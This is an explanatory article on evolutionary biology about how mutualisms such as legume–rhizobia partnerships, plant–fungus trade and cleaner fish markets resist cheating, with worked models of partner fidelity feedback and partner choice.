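# Partner fidelity feedback, partner choice and host sanctions: how mutualisms resist cheating

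## Mutualism and the problem of cheating

A mutualism is a relationship between two species in which each has higher fitness than it would without the other, meaning more surviving offspring or, for a bacterium, more descendant cells. Most plants need fungi or bacteria around their roots to grow well, coral reefs depend on a partnership between polyps and algae, and nearly every animal carries microbes that help it digest food. In many mutualisms, a much larger partner, called the host, houses or feeds a smaller one, called the symbiont, which lives in or on it. The word "symbiosis" refers only to the close physical association, which can also be parasitic, as Bshary and Bronstein (2004) note in *Game Structures in Mutualistic Interactions*. They also use "cooperate" without implying intention. A bacterium cooperates if what it does raises its partner's fitness.

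A cheater is a partner that gains fitness by giving less than others give while still taking the benefits. A symbiont in poor condition may also give little, but if it gains nothing by doing so, it is ineffective rather than a cheater. Biologists still disagree about where to draw the line, but *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) ties the concept to relative fitness. This makes sense because only a partner that outreproduces its more cooperative rivals will spread and weaken the mutualism.

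Some mutualisms need no special explanation, because the benefit is a by-product of something the giver would do anyway. Help is harder to explain when it reduces the giver's own survival or reproduction. Such help spreads only if individuals that give it leave more offspring than members of their own species that give less. Doing better than they would without a partner is not enough. Biologists often describe the situation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better still by defecting, whatever the other does. If strangers play it only once, both defect. Within a species, kin selection often explains why individuals help each other, because relatives share copies of the helper's genes. Bshary and Bronstein point out that this cannot explain why one species helps another.

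### Ten strains on one host

Suppose a strain of bacteria gives up 1 unit of fitness to make something its host needs, and the healthier host provides 5 units in return, divided evenly among all the strains living on it. A strain alone on its host gets all 5 units, a net gain of 4. A strain that shares the host with nine others gets only 0.5 units back from its contribution, while its competitors get the other 4.5. Contributing leaves it 0.5 units worse off, so it would do better to withhold.

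| Strains contributing, out of ten | Net gain of each contributor | Net gain of each withholder | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | – | 40 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 36 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If all ten strains contribute, each nets 4. If one stops, it nets 4.5 and its nine neighbours fall to 3.5. A strain gains the same half unit by stopping however many others contribute, so the incentive never goes away, and it leads step by step to the bottom row, where nobody gets anything. With nine contributors, every strain still profits from living on the host, but this mutual benefit does not stop strains from ceasing to contribute.

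In a tragedy of the commons, individuals pursuing their own advantage deplete a resource that all of them would be better off preserving. *Controlling the reproductive fate of rhizobia* (Oono, Denison and Kiers, 2009) applies this idea to bacteria that share a plant. The strains all benefit from feeding the plant, but each might increase its own reproduction relative to the others by feeding it less.

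Whether a strain gains by contributing depends on how many strains share the host. With *n* strains, a contributor gets back 5/*n* from its own investment, which exceeds the cost of 1 only when there are fewer than five strains. Sharp and Foster (2022), in *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, express the same point through relatedness, *R*, which measures how well the genotype of one cell predicts the genotypes of the other cells of its species in that host. With a single strain, *R* is 1. With ten randomly drawn strains, it is 0.1, and when one cell helps the host, nine in ten share the benefit without contributing. Contributing is advantageous if *R* times the benefit exceeds the cost. With ten strains in the example, 0.1 × 5 is 0.5, which is less than the cost of 1.

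In this example, a strain would gain by contributing if it received more than a fifth of the return on its contribution, instead of a tenth. Alternatively, the host could penalise withholding. A penalty above 0.5 leaves a lone withholder worse off than if it had contributed, and a penalty above 1 also leaves it worse off than its nine contributing neighbours. The lower threshold is enough if descendants from many hosts mix and compete with one another, but the penalty must exceed 1 if a strain competes mostly with those it shared a host with.

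More generally, Shou (2015) argues in *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* that where cheaters and cooperators have equal access to a partner's help and cheaters always do better, cooperation can last only if groups differ enough in how many cooperators they contain. Her example has two groups of six. In each group, a cooperator leaves one offspring and helps every other member to leave one more, while a cheater leaves two offspring and helps nobody. The cooperators' share falls from 1/6 to 1/16 in the group that starts with one cooperator, and from 5/6 to 25/32 in the group that starts with five. Across the two groups together, however, their share rises from 50% to about 54%, because the group with five cooperators grows to twice the size of the other. If both groups had started with three cooperators, they would have grown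 equally, and nothing would have offset the cooperators' decline within each group.

Short microbial generations also favour cheats. A human generation takes about thirty years, while gut bacteria divide on a scale of hours, so strains that grow slightly faster by not helping the host have thousands of generations in which to take over. Sharp and Foster included this difference in an evolutionary model where hosts and microbes could invest in each other, and where helping a host increased the success of its microbes in the next host generation. Cooperation evolved when relatedness was high, benefits were large relative to the fitness lost by helping, and the microbes went through few generations per host. As the number of generations rose, cooperation collapsed and the hosts stopped investing as well. The result held under several assumptions about how microbial help translates into host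 benefit, and for values chosen to resemble the human gut, even though the available estimates of relatedness there are fairly high. Cooperation usually recovered once hosts in the model could evolve ways of favouring helpful microbes over unhelpful ones. The model can show only that mutual benefit is insufficient under its assumptions, but those assumptions describe a great many symbioses.

### How symbionts reach new hosts

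How well a mutualism resists cheating depends largely on where hosts get their symbionts. Under vertical transmission, offspring inherit them from a parent. Mitochondria, the energy-supplying compartments of animal and plant cells, are descended from bacteria and are inherited this way. Inside a single cell, a mitochondrion that puts less into serving the cell and more into copying itself will displace the others. But its descendants can live only in that cell's descendants, and a poorly served cell leaves fewer of them. Shou notes that helpful mitochondria can therefore persist, provided their frequency varies greatly from host to host.

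Under horizontal transmission, each new host acquires its symbionts from the environment. A strain's descendants therefore end up on other, unrelated hosts, and the old host's condition no longer affects them once they have left. Horizontal transmission alone need not destroy a mutualism, because a strain that has a host to itself for a season still receives the full benefit of its help during that season, as in the one-strain case above. Mutualism is hardest to explain when transmission is horizontal and each host carries many strains, because the helper's competitors take most of the immediate benefit and the helper's descendants gain nothing from the host's later health. Many successful mutualisms are of this kind. Biologists interested in this problem have most closely studied the partnership between legumes and the bacteria in their roots.

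### Legumes and rhizobia

Legumes are the plant family that includes peas, beans, soybeans and clovers. Rhizobia are soil bacteria that can convert nitrogen gas, which plants cannot use, into usable ammonia. Their association with legumes is about 65 million years old, according to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*. Crop legumes and their rhizobia fix about 21 million tonnes of nitrogen a year.

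A legume seedling starts without rhizobia and has to pick them up from the soil, so transmission is horizontal. *Developmental fates and N2-fixing efficiency of terminally-differentiated versus undifferentiated bacteroids* (Sánchez-Cañizares, Ledermann and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens. The roots release compounds called flavonoids. Rhizobia that detect them produce signal molecules, which are short sugar chains with a fatty tail. When receptors in the root detect these molecules, the plant begins to let the bacteria in. The bacteria usually enter through a root hair and grow down it through a narrow tube called the infection thread, until plant cells engulf them and enclose them in a membrane. The root forms a small organ, the nodule, around them.

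Inside the nodule, the rhizobia turn into bacteroids, the form that fixes nitrogen. Bacteroids switch off many of the genes they used in the soil and concentrate on fixation. The plant feeds them carbon as small organic acids such as malate, which they use to power the conversion of nitrogen gas to ammonia. The ammonia passes to the plant, which uses it to make amino acids. Oxygen in the nodule must be scarce because it damages the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. This scarcity also hampers the reactions by which bacteroids would otherwise use the ammonia themselves, so they have little option but to release it. The burden on the bacteria is therefore fixation itself, which uses carbon and energy that could have gone into their own growth and reserves.

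A strain can therefore cheat by forming nodules and taking the plant's carbon while fixing little or no nitrogen. Some soils contain many strains that fix little, and legumes cannot simply keep them out because they do not consistently recognise parasitic rhizobia (Denison, 2000, *Legume Sanctions and the Evolution of Symbiotic Cooperation by Rhizobia*). Each plant also forms many nodules. The peas that Sánchez-Cañizares and colleagues grew had about 89 each and the beans about 125. Those plants received a single strain, but in ordinary soil a root system with that many nodules typically houses several strains, all living off the same plant's photosynthesis, as in the ten-strain example.

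When a nodule ages, it breaks down and releases rhizobia into the soil, where they may survive to infect another plant. The number that escape alive is a large part of their fitness.

Which bacteria leave the nodule depends on the host species. In soybean and common bean, bacteroids remain simple rods about the size of free-living cells, with one or two copies of their chromosome, and can resume growth once outside. Pea belongs to a group of legumes that produce antimicrobial peptides in their nodule cells, in some species hundreds of different ones. These peptides make a bacteroid copy its chromosome repeatedly without dividing. It swells, often into a Y shape, and never reproduces again. The bacteria that leave a pea nodule are those that had not yet turned into bacteroids and so never fixed nitrogen.

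The plant seems to benefit from this. Sánchez-Cañizares and colleagues compared peas and beans using two strains of rhizobia that were nearly identical except for the piece of DNA that fits them to their host. The pea bacteroids had nearly five times the volume of the bean bacteroids, and each fixed two to three times as much nitrogen per hour. Some of that difference is due to size, but the pea bacteroids also fixed about a third more nitrogen per unit of bacterial protein.

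This difference determines which plant responses can affect the evolution of cheating. If a soybean plant could starve one idle bacteroid, that bacteroid would leave fewer descendants. Starving one idle bacteroid in a pea nodule has no direct effect on the next generation, because that bacteroid could not reproduce anyway. To have an effect, the plant's response must reach the bacteroid's reproductive relatives, for example by targeting the whole nodule. Nodule shape is a poor guide to whether bacteroids can reproduce. Soybean nodules are round and stop growing, while pea nodules are elongated and keep a growing tip. But *Symbiotic peptides modulate rhizobial physiology without terminal differentiation* describes the black locust tree and its relatives, which lack the peptides and whose nodules also keep a growing tip, yet whose bacteroids can generally still reproduce.

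### The names of the mechanisms

Biologists have proposed three main ways a mutualism could resist cheating. In partner fidelity feedback, a cooperator makes its partner healthier, and the healthier partner automatically gives more back. In partner choice, an organism interacts with better partners in preference to worse ones. In host sanctions, the host responds after the partnership has begun, lowering the fitness of symbionts that contribute little.

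The terms "partner fidelity" and "partner choice" go back to Bull and Rice (1991), in *Distinguishing mechanisms for the evolution of co-operation*. Theorists at the time relied mostly on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet repeatedly and can respond to a defection in the next round. Bull and Rice called this "partner-fidelity" and argued that a few mutualisms worked differently. They suggested that yuccas and yucca moths, or figs and fig wasps, may interact only once, but that one side can reward cooperative partners over uncooperative ones before any exploitation takes place, which they called "partner-choice". The repeated game has described nature poorly. Bshary and Bronstein cite a workshop on the evolution of cooperation whose participants could not find one suspected mutualism that had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and in which the partners also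 behaved as the cooperative solutions to the repeated game predict.

In 2004, Sachs and colleagues recast the distinction between partner fidelity feedback and partner choice in the form that most later work uses. In their version, partner fidelity feedback requires only that two partners stay together long enough for the effects of helping or harming the other to return to the partner that caused them. Neither has to recognise or respond to what the other did. Sachs and colleagues sorted many older terms under the two headings, including "sanctions", which Denison had applied to legumes in 2000. They placed the legume case under partner choice because they held that a host can choose among its partners after taking them in as well as before. Others have since placed the same case under partner fidelity feedback.

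## Partner fidelity feedback

In partner fidelity feedback, an organism's effect on its partner's condition comes back to affect the organism itself. A strain of rhizobia that fixes more nitrogen, for example, lets its plant grow more leaves. The leaves make more sugar, more sugar reaches the roots, and the strain, if it is still there, takes up part of it. The plant does not have to detect which strain fixed the nitrogen. Likewise, a strain that stunts its plant will have less sugar to live on. Some biologists argue that even the apparent penalties that legumes and yuccas impose on poor partners are feedback of this kind and not sanctions.

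### How much of the benefit returns

Contributing raises the giver's fitness if

share returned to the giver × total benefit > cost.

Whether a strain gains by contributing depends only on its share of the return from its own contribution, because it receives its share of the return from other strains' contributions either way. In the ten-strain example, a strain receives a tenth of the return but would need more than a fifth to gain by contributing. With only three strains on the host, it receives a third and gets back 1.67 units for each unit it gives up.

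Even then, a contributor does worse than a neighbour that withholds. If one of the three strains stops contributing, it nets 3.33 units and the other two net 2.33 each. But strains on hosts where all three contribute net 4 each, so the withholder does better than its neighbours but worse than strains in the wider population. The condition therefore holds only if strains from many hosts compete with one another.

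Sharp and Foster build the returned share into their model through relatedness, *R*. A symbiont that invests *b* in its host receives the feedback term

*p* = *R* × *b* × *x* + (1 − *R*) × *b̄* × *x*,

where *x* is the benefit to the host from each unit of help and *b̄* is the symbionts' average investment. The first part is the symbiont's own help coming back to it. The second comes from the symbionts around it and does not depend on what it does itself. As strains multiply and *R* falls, weight moves from the first part to the second.

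The model converts this term into symbiont fitness by multiplying it by the host's investment, *a*, and by *y*, the benefit symbionts get from each unit of host help. Without host control, one more unit of help lowers a symbiont's fitness by 1 unit and returns *a* × *x* × *y* × *R*. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 2, as in the standard runs, and the host invests half the maximum. A strain alone on the host then gets back 2 units of fitness for each unit it loses. With two equal strains, each gets back 1 unit, and with ten, each gets back 0.2.

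The host is better placed because it does not share its return with rival hosts. It gains by investing whenever *x* × *y* × *b̄* exceeds 1, regardless of relatedness. If the host invests nothing, *a* is 0, and a symbiont that helps it gets nothing back, however few strains there are. Feedback in this model cannot start if neither side cooperates, so Sharp and Foster gave both hosts and symbionts some cooperation at the outset.

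The feedback term drops out of the equation for competition inside a host because all the strains there share the benefit. They compete on growth rate alone, so even a small disadvantage compounds over the many bacterial generations in one host's life. If a strain grows 1% more slowly than its rivals, its ratio to them falls to about 37% of its starting value after 100 generations, and to less than 0.005% after 1,000. Starting each host with a single strain would not prevent this for long, since mutation and immigration introduce others.

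Symbionts can also face competition when hosts pass them to their offspring. *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs* describes laboratory-evolved gut bacteria that outcompeted a stinkbug's native symbiont, even though the insect normally passes that symbiont to its young. The evolved bacteria gave the insect much smaller reproductive benefits. This shows that a bacterium can outcompete another inside a host while helping the host less, but it does not show that the bacteria won because they helped less.

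### Why groups have to differ

A withholder can thus gain on its own host and still lose overall. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates the two effects. For a population divided into groups, it states that

average final group size × change in the cooperators' overall share = covariance of final group size with the group's initial share of cooperators + average of (final group size × change in share within the group).

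The covariance is positive if groups with more cooperators grow larger, and the last term is negative if cheaters reproduce more than cooperators within each group. Cooperators increase overall when the positive covariance is larger in magnitude than the negative last term.

Shou applies this to her two groups of six, which start with one and five cooperators and grow to 16 and 32, for an average final size of 24. Each group's final size differs from that average by 8, and its initial share of cooperators differs from one half by 1/3. The group with more cooperators ends up larger, so the covariance is positive, at 8 × 1/3, or 2.67. The cooperators' share falls by about 0.10 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, and multiplying each change by the group's final size gives −1.67 in each case, so the average is also −1.67. Adding this to the covariance gives 1, and dividing by the average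 size of 24 gives the overall rise of about 4 percentage points.

Shou's rules of reproduction give quite different results when the same six cooperators and six cheaters divide in other ways:

| Cooperators in each group of six | Covariance term | Within-group term | Cooperators' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | −3.00 | 37.5% |
| 2 and 4 | 0.67 | −2.67 | 41.7% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.67 | −1.67 | 54.2% |
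| 0 and 6 | 6.00 | 0 | 75.0% |

Cooperators gain overall only if the groups differ enough. With two cooperators in one group and four in the other, the more cooperative group grows larger, but the cooperators' overall share still falls. In the 1-and-5 case, their overall share rises after a single round of growth, but their share within each group falls, so the gain cannot last unless something keeps creating new differences between groups.

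Shou's definition of partner fidelity feedback therefore requires groups to differ greatly, by chance, in their share of cooperators. The groups must also last long enough for cooperators to benefit from cooperating. Population bottlenecks can create these differences between groups. If a single cell founds each group, the group begins as all cooperators or all cheaters, as in the last row of the table. Bottlenecks can happen when a few individuals colonize a new area or when cheaters cause a population to crash.

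Mitochondria pass through a bottleneck of this kind. They carry their own small genomes, and an animal can have a mixture of working and defective ones. Few of these genomes pass into each developing egg cell, so eggs from the same mother differ widely in how many defective copies they receive. In birds and mammals, most egg cells die before they mature, and one hypothesis is that this removes the cells with the worst mitochondria, along with the defective genomes they carry.

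### Cooperating yeast on a gel

Momeni, Waite and Shou (2013), in *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating*, tested feedback in yeast that could not recognise partners. They engineered three strains that could not interbreed. The green strain needed adenine, a component of DNA, and released lysine, an amino acid. The red strain needed lysine and released adenine, so red and green could support each other. The blue strain was a cheater that needed green's lysine but released no adenine, and it grew about 2% faster than red when lysine was plentiful.

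The researchers scattered equal numbers of the three strains at random on agarose gel and measured them after six to eight generations. On gel that already contained both nutrients, blue increased relative to red, as expected from its faster growth. On gel without them, red increased relative to blue. There, red and green cells had grown into tall, mixed mounds, with the blue cells stuck around the edges.

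Simulations of the experiment show how this pattern could arise. Lysine does not travel far, so red and blue cells both grow best close to green ones, and both pile up over them. Green cells next to red ones receive adenine, so they grow and pile up over the red cells, which brings lysine to more red cells. Green cells next to blue ones receive no adenine and barely grow, so the blue cells soon run short of lysine. Among simulated strains that released some adenine but less than red, those that released less ended up with fewer green neighbours. Momeni and colleagues warn that an observer could easily mistake such a result for partner recognition.

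Mixing the cells should undo the advantage, because it gives cheaters the same access to green cells as cooperators. In simulations it did, and blue won. In the first laboratory test, six communities stirred daily had different outcomes, because the shortage of lysine strongly favoured new mutations and whichever strain acquired the best one took over. The researchers then used two mixed cultures that had already adapted to scarce lysine, in which blue grew about 8% faster than red. Blue won in liquid and in stirred communities on gel, but red won on undisturbed gel. The researchers had chosen these cultures because blue was already gaining in them, so its success in liquid was expected, and the informative result is that red won when the same cells stayed in place.

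Staying in place was not always enough for red to beat blue. When the starting cells were dense enough to cover the gel, red gained only at the edge, where the community was expanding into open space. In simulations where nutrients spread instantly to every cell, cheaters won. A blue mutant that was much better at taking up scarce lysine also beat red on undisturbed gel. It consumed the lysine before red could use it, so red got too little in return for helping green.

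### One plant and one fungus

Mycorrhizal fungi live in and around plant roots and supply phosphorus and other minerals in exchange for carbon. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025) asked whether feedback alone could sustain such a trade. In their model, one plant and one fungus are paired for ten rounds, and neither can choose, punish or leave its partner. In each round, the plant gathers carbon and the fungus gathers phosphorus, each in an amount equal to its own size. Each can also gather some of the other resource for itself, with an efficiency between 0 and 100%. They then exchange resources, and each grows by the amount of whichever resource it has less of.

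If *X* and *Y* are the sizes of the plant and the fungus, the plant grows in each round by the smaller of

*αX* + *εY* (its phosphorus) and (1 − *γ*)*X* (the carbon it has left),

where *α* is the plant's efficiency at gathering phosphorus, *ε* is the fraction of its phosphorus that the fungus gives away, and *γ* is the fraction of its carbon that the plant gives away. The equation for the fungus is the mirror image. A negative fraction means that an organism takes from its partner instead of giving.

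Suppose the plant and the fungus both start at size 1 and have an efficiency of 10%. Without trade, each grows by a tenth per round and ends at about 2.6. If each gives away 45%, both end at about 80. If the plant gives only 35% while the fungus still gives 45%, the plant keeps carbon it cannot use, because phosphorus limits its growth. The fungus grows more slowly and has less phosphorus to pass on, so the plant ends at about 60. Withholding carbon therefore harms the plant even though the fungus does not respond to it.

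Grasso and colleagues let the fractions evolve for up to 2,000 generations under 231 combinations of the two efficiencies. In 66% of the combinations, they found a stable strategy that benefited both partners. In another 8%, the stable strategies straddled the border between mutualism and parasitism, and in 25% there were none. The test of stability was lenient, since only one of 36 runs starting from a strategy had to stay near it for 500 generations. But in most combinations, runs that reached the stable region never left.

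Whether a population reached mutualism depended on where it started. Many runs passed through parasitism, with one partner gaining at the other's expense, before settling into mutualism. Others went from parasitism to extinction. Parasitism could occur only if at least one organism could gather some of both resources, because a fully dependent partner died when the other exploited it.

Extinction was most likely once both partners began taking resources from each other. A plant that takes carbon from the fungus doesn't grow more from the carbon, but it leaves the fungus smaller and less able to take the plant's phosphorus. The same is true in reverse of a fungus that takes phosphorus from the plant. Selection therefore favoured increasingly damaging strategies until one or both populations died out. Where selection was weak, populations also drifted into extinction by chance. No stable strategy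 existed if either partner's efficiency was 95% or more.

### Is mutual benefit enough?

Grasso and colleagues contrast their result with the widely held view that mutual benefit alone cannot keep a mutualism stable. Sharp and Foster reach that conclusion for diverse, long-lived microbiomes, but the two models differ in both the returned share and the cost. In the trade model, a fungus that has a plant to itself receives the whole return on its phosphorus, like a strain with an *R* of 1. Every unit of help has a cost to the symbiont in Sharp and Foster's model, whereas a plant in the trade model can give away surplus carbon at no cost, so any positive share of the return is enough to favor giving it.

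Grasso and colleagues argue that many earlier models of trade assumed that giving always lowers the giver's fitness, and so assumed the temptation to cheat that they were meant to explain. The criticism is fair, and other researchers have also questioned whether feeding a fungus always lowers a plant's fitness. But real plants usually trade with several fungi, and each fungus with several plants. Grasso and colleagues accept that adding more partners could destabilise the mutualism in their model, because it would loosen the link between one partner's fitness and the other's. Their result is good evidence that feedback alone can sustain cooperation in a lasting pair, but much weaker evidence about a root system that many fungi share.

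Partner fidelity feedback may explain more about how partnerships between plants and fungi began. Present-day plants and fungi can favour better partners, but the signalling and physiology this requires must have evolved in steps. Phosphorus is highly concentrated in the fungal threads inside a root and may simply leak out of them. A plant that grew better on this phosphorus would have had more carbon for the fungus long before either could tell a good partner from a bad one.

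## Partner choice and biological markets

Partner fidelity feedback weakens as more strains share a host, but partner choice can work well with many possible partners because the chooser has alternatives. A partner that gives more then gains by being chosen more often, even if it gets no benefit from the chooser's better health.

### The option to leave

An animal that is stuck with one partner can respond to poor treatment only by withholding its own help or by attacking, which biologists call partner control. An animal with a choice of partners can also leave. *Free to choose* calls this possibility an "outside option". Its value depends on how much benefit another partner would provide and how much benefit is lost in finding one. If the best alternative would provide 4 units of benefit and finding it uses up 1, the animal gains by leaving only when its current partner provides less than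 3.

Denim and Tweed's *Choosing your partner is only as helpful as the partners you have* (2011) describes a model by Akçay and Simms that applies similar reasoning to a legume with two nodules. A partner that wants better terms stops supplying the other and holds out until its losses from going without exceed what the better terms would be worth. The plant can hold out longer against one nodule if the other is supplying plenty of nitrogen, but it has little bargaining power if both are poor.

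Leaving also puts no pressure on a partner that can replace the leaver at once. As Bshary and Bronstein point out, cheating is riskier for members of the more abundant side. An abandoned cheater from that side may wait a long time for another partner, while the partner that left easily finds a replacement.

### Supply and demand

In *Biological markets* (1994), and again in 1995, Noë and Hammerstein treated such partnerships as trade between two classes of organism. Each class has something the other cannot easily get elsewhere, such as food, shelter or protection. In their 1994 model, they assumed that nobody can take these things by force, and that members of the same class compete by offering more instead of fighting. Members of the scarcer class can always find a partner, so they can be choosy, and members of the more numerous class have to outbid one another.

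Models based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma are used to study how an individual can stop its partner from cheating. Noë and Hammerstein left cheating out of their market model, partly because many offers cannot be withdrawn. For example, some plants grow small food bodies for the ants that defend them, and the food stays available once it has grown. The market model is about how much food the plant must offer.

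They illustrate the effect of competition with two imaginary animals. A snake guards a nest in the desert, and a bird that lays its eggs there shades both clutches with its tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird, and six with a long-tailed one. A place in the nest is worth six eggs to the bird, which loses the equivalent of one egg by growing a short tail or three by growing a long one. The bird has to grow its tail before the snake accepts or rejects it.

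If only one bird applies, the snake does best to accept it whatever its tail, since four eggs are better than two. The bird therefore grows a short tail and nets 5. If two birds apply for the one place, the snake can take the one with the longer tail, or either at random if they match. Each bird's expected payoff is then:

| | Other bird has a short tail | Other bird has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
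| Short tail | 2 | −1 |
| Long tail | 3 | 0 |

Each bird does better with a long tail whatever the other does, so both grow one. The snake now gets six eggs instead of four. The bird it accepts nets 3 and the other loses 3, so the birds average 0, but they would have averaged 2 if both had short tails. The snake gets the extra eggs only because a second bird is available.

In a larger market, a slight surplus on one side may not be enough to change the terms. Suppose a trader in the more numerous class gains 6 from a deal, minus 1 if it made a poor offer or 3 if it made a good one, and that a trader without a partner gains and loses nothing. With four such traders for every three partners, if all make poor offers, each finds a partner three times in four and gains 3.75 on average. A trader making a good offer would always find a partner but gain only 3. With two traders per partner, a poor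 offer gains only 2.5 on average, so a good offer is worthwhile. Good offers become worthwhile at a ratio of (6 − 1)/(6 − 3), or five traders to three partners. This is the approximate threshold that Noë and Hammerstein give for markets in which comparing offers takes little effort. Over a narrow range of ratios, good offers and poor offers can both be stable.

Some animals seem to adjust their behavior to supply. Female scorpionflies, which receive an insect from the male at mating, reject males with small prey when many males are offering prey, but accept any prey when few are. The caterpillars of some butterflies feed ants a sugary liquid in return for protection. In one experiment that Noë and Hammerstein cite, a caterpillar produced more liquid when the number of ants attending it rose from one to two, but less when many attended. The decline fits the theory, though the initial rise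 needs another explanation. Ants also tend aphids for their sugary waste, and when an experimenter gave ants a better source of sugar, they began to eat the aphids instead.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

The best-studied biological market is on coral reefs, where a small fish called the cleaner wrasse eats parasites off other fish, its clients. It prefers to eat the mucus that protects the clients' skin. A client often jolts when a cleaner bites it, so observers use jolts as a sign of cheating. Bshary and Noë report in *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics* that a cleaner has between 800 and 3,000 interactions a day. Resident clients have small territories with access to only one cleaning station, while visitors range more widely and can use other stations.

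When a visitor and a resident arrive together, the cleaner usually serves the visitor first. This might be because visitors can leave, but they also tend to be larger, and larger fish often carry more parasites. To separate these explanations, Bshary and Grutter replaced the clients with two plastic plates carrying equal amounts of prawn (*Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force in the payoff*). If a cleaner fed first from the "resident" plate, the researchers pulled the "visitor" plate away. If it fed first from the visitor plate, the resident plate stayed, and the cleaner could eat from both.

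Twelve cleaners each had two sessions of five trials, followed by two more with the plates' roles reversed. The cleaners showed no clear preference in the first session with each arrangement. In the second session, 10 of the 12 mostly fed from the visitor plate first before the reversal, and 11 did after it. In another experiment, the researchers withdrew whichever plate the cleaner ignored and brought back only the resident plate. Eleven of the 12 came to prefer the visitor plate.

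Since the plates held the same food, the cleaners must have been responding to how the plates behaved. They need not have understood what a client might do. Bshary and Grutter suggest that the cleaners could have succeeded by simply avoiding the plate they had emptied last. Even so, Bshary and Noë report that most of the chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys in a later comparison failed to learn the task within 100 trials, while all six adult cleaners learned it.

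Residents wait longer because they have no alternative cleaner, but they do not seem to be bitten more once body size is taken into account. They often chase a cleaner that bites them, and the cleaner then treats them better at the next visit. In *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter used plates to test the effects of fleeing and chasing, and found that each led cleaners to eat more of the food they liked less. Clients that could eat the cleaner receive excellent service whether or not they can visit other stations. Access to other cleaners therefore explains only part of how well a cleaner treats a client.

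Clients can also avoid a bad cleaner by watching how it treats other clients. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter put a client between two cleaners, each behind a one-way mirror with a model fish. One cleaner spent about 250 seconds eating prawn off its model, while the other spent about 20 seconds with its model. The researchers tested 14 clients in 2002 and another 14 in 2003. In both years, when clients were near a cleaner, they spent significantly more than half of that time beside the one that seemed to be cleaning. This shows that clients prefer a cleaner they have seen working, but the experiment did not test whether they can recognise a cheat, because the other cleaner was idle and did not bite its model.

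The same researchers then tested whether an audience changes a cleaner's behaviour. They offered 24 cleaners plates with two flakes of fish food, which cleaners like less, and two pieces of prawn. Eating a piece of prawn made the plate disappear. For half the cleaners, it also made a second plate disappear, as if a watching client had left. These cleaners could get the most food, five items, by eating only the flakes on the first plate, then both flakes and a piece of prawn on the second. Eating prawn from the first plate left them with three items at most. They ate only flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 trials out of 20, compared with 1.5 for cleaners whose second plate stayed regardless. The audience made them more cooperative, although they still ate prawn from the first plate in most trials.

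Market theory has done less well at predicting what happens when cleaners become scarce. After researchers removed almost half the cleaners from a reef, the rest should have been able to bite more because clients had fewer alternatives, but the clients did not jolt more often. Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Marine Cleaning Mutualism Defies Standard Logic of Supply and Demand*, explain this through diminishing returns. A cleaner with plenty of food gains little from an extra bite of mucus, so it has less reason to risk losing the client.

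Later experiments support part of this explanation. In *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging*, Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2025) found that well-fed cleaners caused fewer jolts than hungry ones, both in the field and in three laboratory experiments with real clients. When cleaners ate from plates instead, being well fed made them more cooperative only if the temptation to eat the preferred food was low. The loss of cleaners still hurt clients by reducing how much cleaning they received, although it did not make each cleaning worse. Clients were cleaned too rarely to make up for the loss, and their blood showed signs of anaemia.

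### What choice requires

A chooser gains nothing if all the available partners are alike. *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms* describes legumes that received 28 different pairs of rhizobial strains. The better a plant kept the inferior strain out of its nodules, the more its growth exceeded what would be expected if it had accepted both strains indiscriminately. Much of this effect may come from two useless strains, which formed few or no nodules when a better one was present.

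Partners can vary across a population but vary little in any one place, which limits the benefit of choosing. Suppose half of all symbionts are good and each host has two candidates. If the candidates are a random draw, half of the hosts meet one good and one bad symbiont, and only these hosts benefit from choosing. A choosy host then gets a good partner 75% of the time, compared with 50% without choice. If neighbouring symbionts are usually relatives and only one host in five meets a mixed pair, the figure falls to 60%. If neighbours are always identical, it falls to 50%, and any effort spent on choosing is wasted.

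Akçay, in *Population structure reduces the benefits from partner choice in mutualism*, models partner choice together with clustering of related symbionts and rewards that hosts give indiscriminately. Strong clustering made choosy hosts and cooperative symbionts less likely to persist together. It could help or harm the cooperative symbionts, depending on how hosts rewarded them. Relatedness among symbionts therefore strengthens partner fidelity feedback, by increasing the share of the benefit that returns to a helper, but weakens partner choice, by leaving hosts less variation to choose from.

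Choosing a partner also requires information about it. An ant can taste nectar before settling on a plant, and a client fish can watch a cleaner fish at work. But a legume meets rhizobia before they have fixed any nitrogen for it, so it has to judge them by signals or by some kind of test.

A chooser must also gain more from comparing partners than it loses by searching. In Noë and Hammerstein's model, a chooser that meets partners one at a time and loses something with each further search may do best to accept whatever it finds, and its partners then do best to offer little. This outcome remains stable even when partners are plentiful. Good offers can be stable too, but only if the chooser loses less from another search than the difference between a good offer and a poor one. The caterpillars fit this pattern, since species whose eggs are laid in clusters close to ants produce much more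 nectar than species that live alone and farther away.

*Game theory in biology* notes that easy switching can also help cheaters, because they can exploit one partner after another. Cleaners have little opportunity to do this because they stay at their stations and clients come to them. Partner choice works best against cheating when the chooser can switch partners easily and the cheater cannot.

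### One host and many symbionts

A legume has many nodules, but a bacterium inside one of them has only that plant, so usually only the host can choose in such a partnership. Having fewer participants can be an advantage even without partner choice. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, modelled two species that meet in random groups, where each does better if the other bears the burden of cooperating. If both evolved at the same rate, the species with fewer participants in each group gained more.

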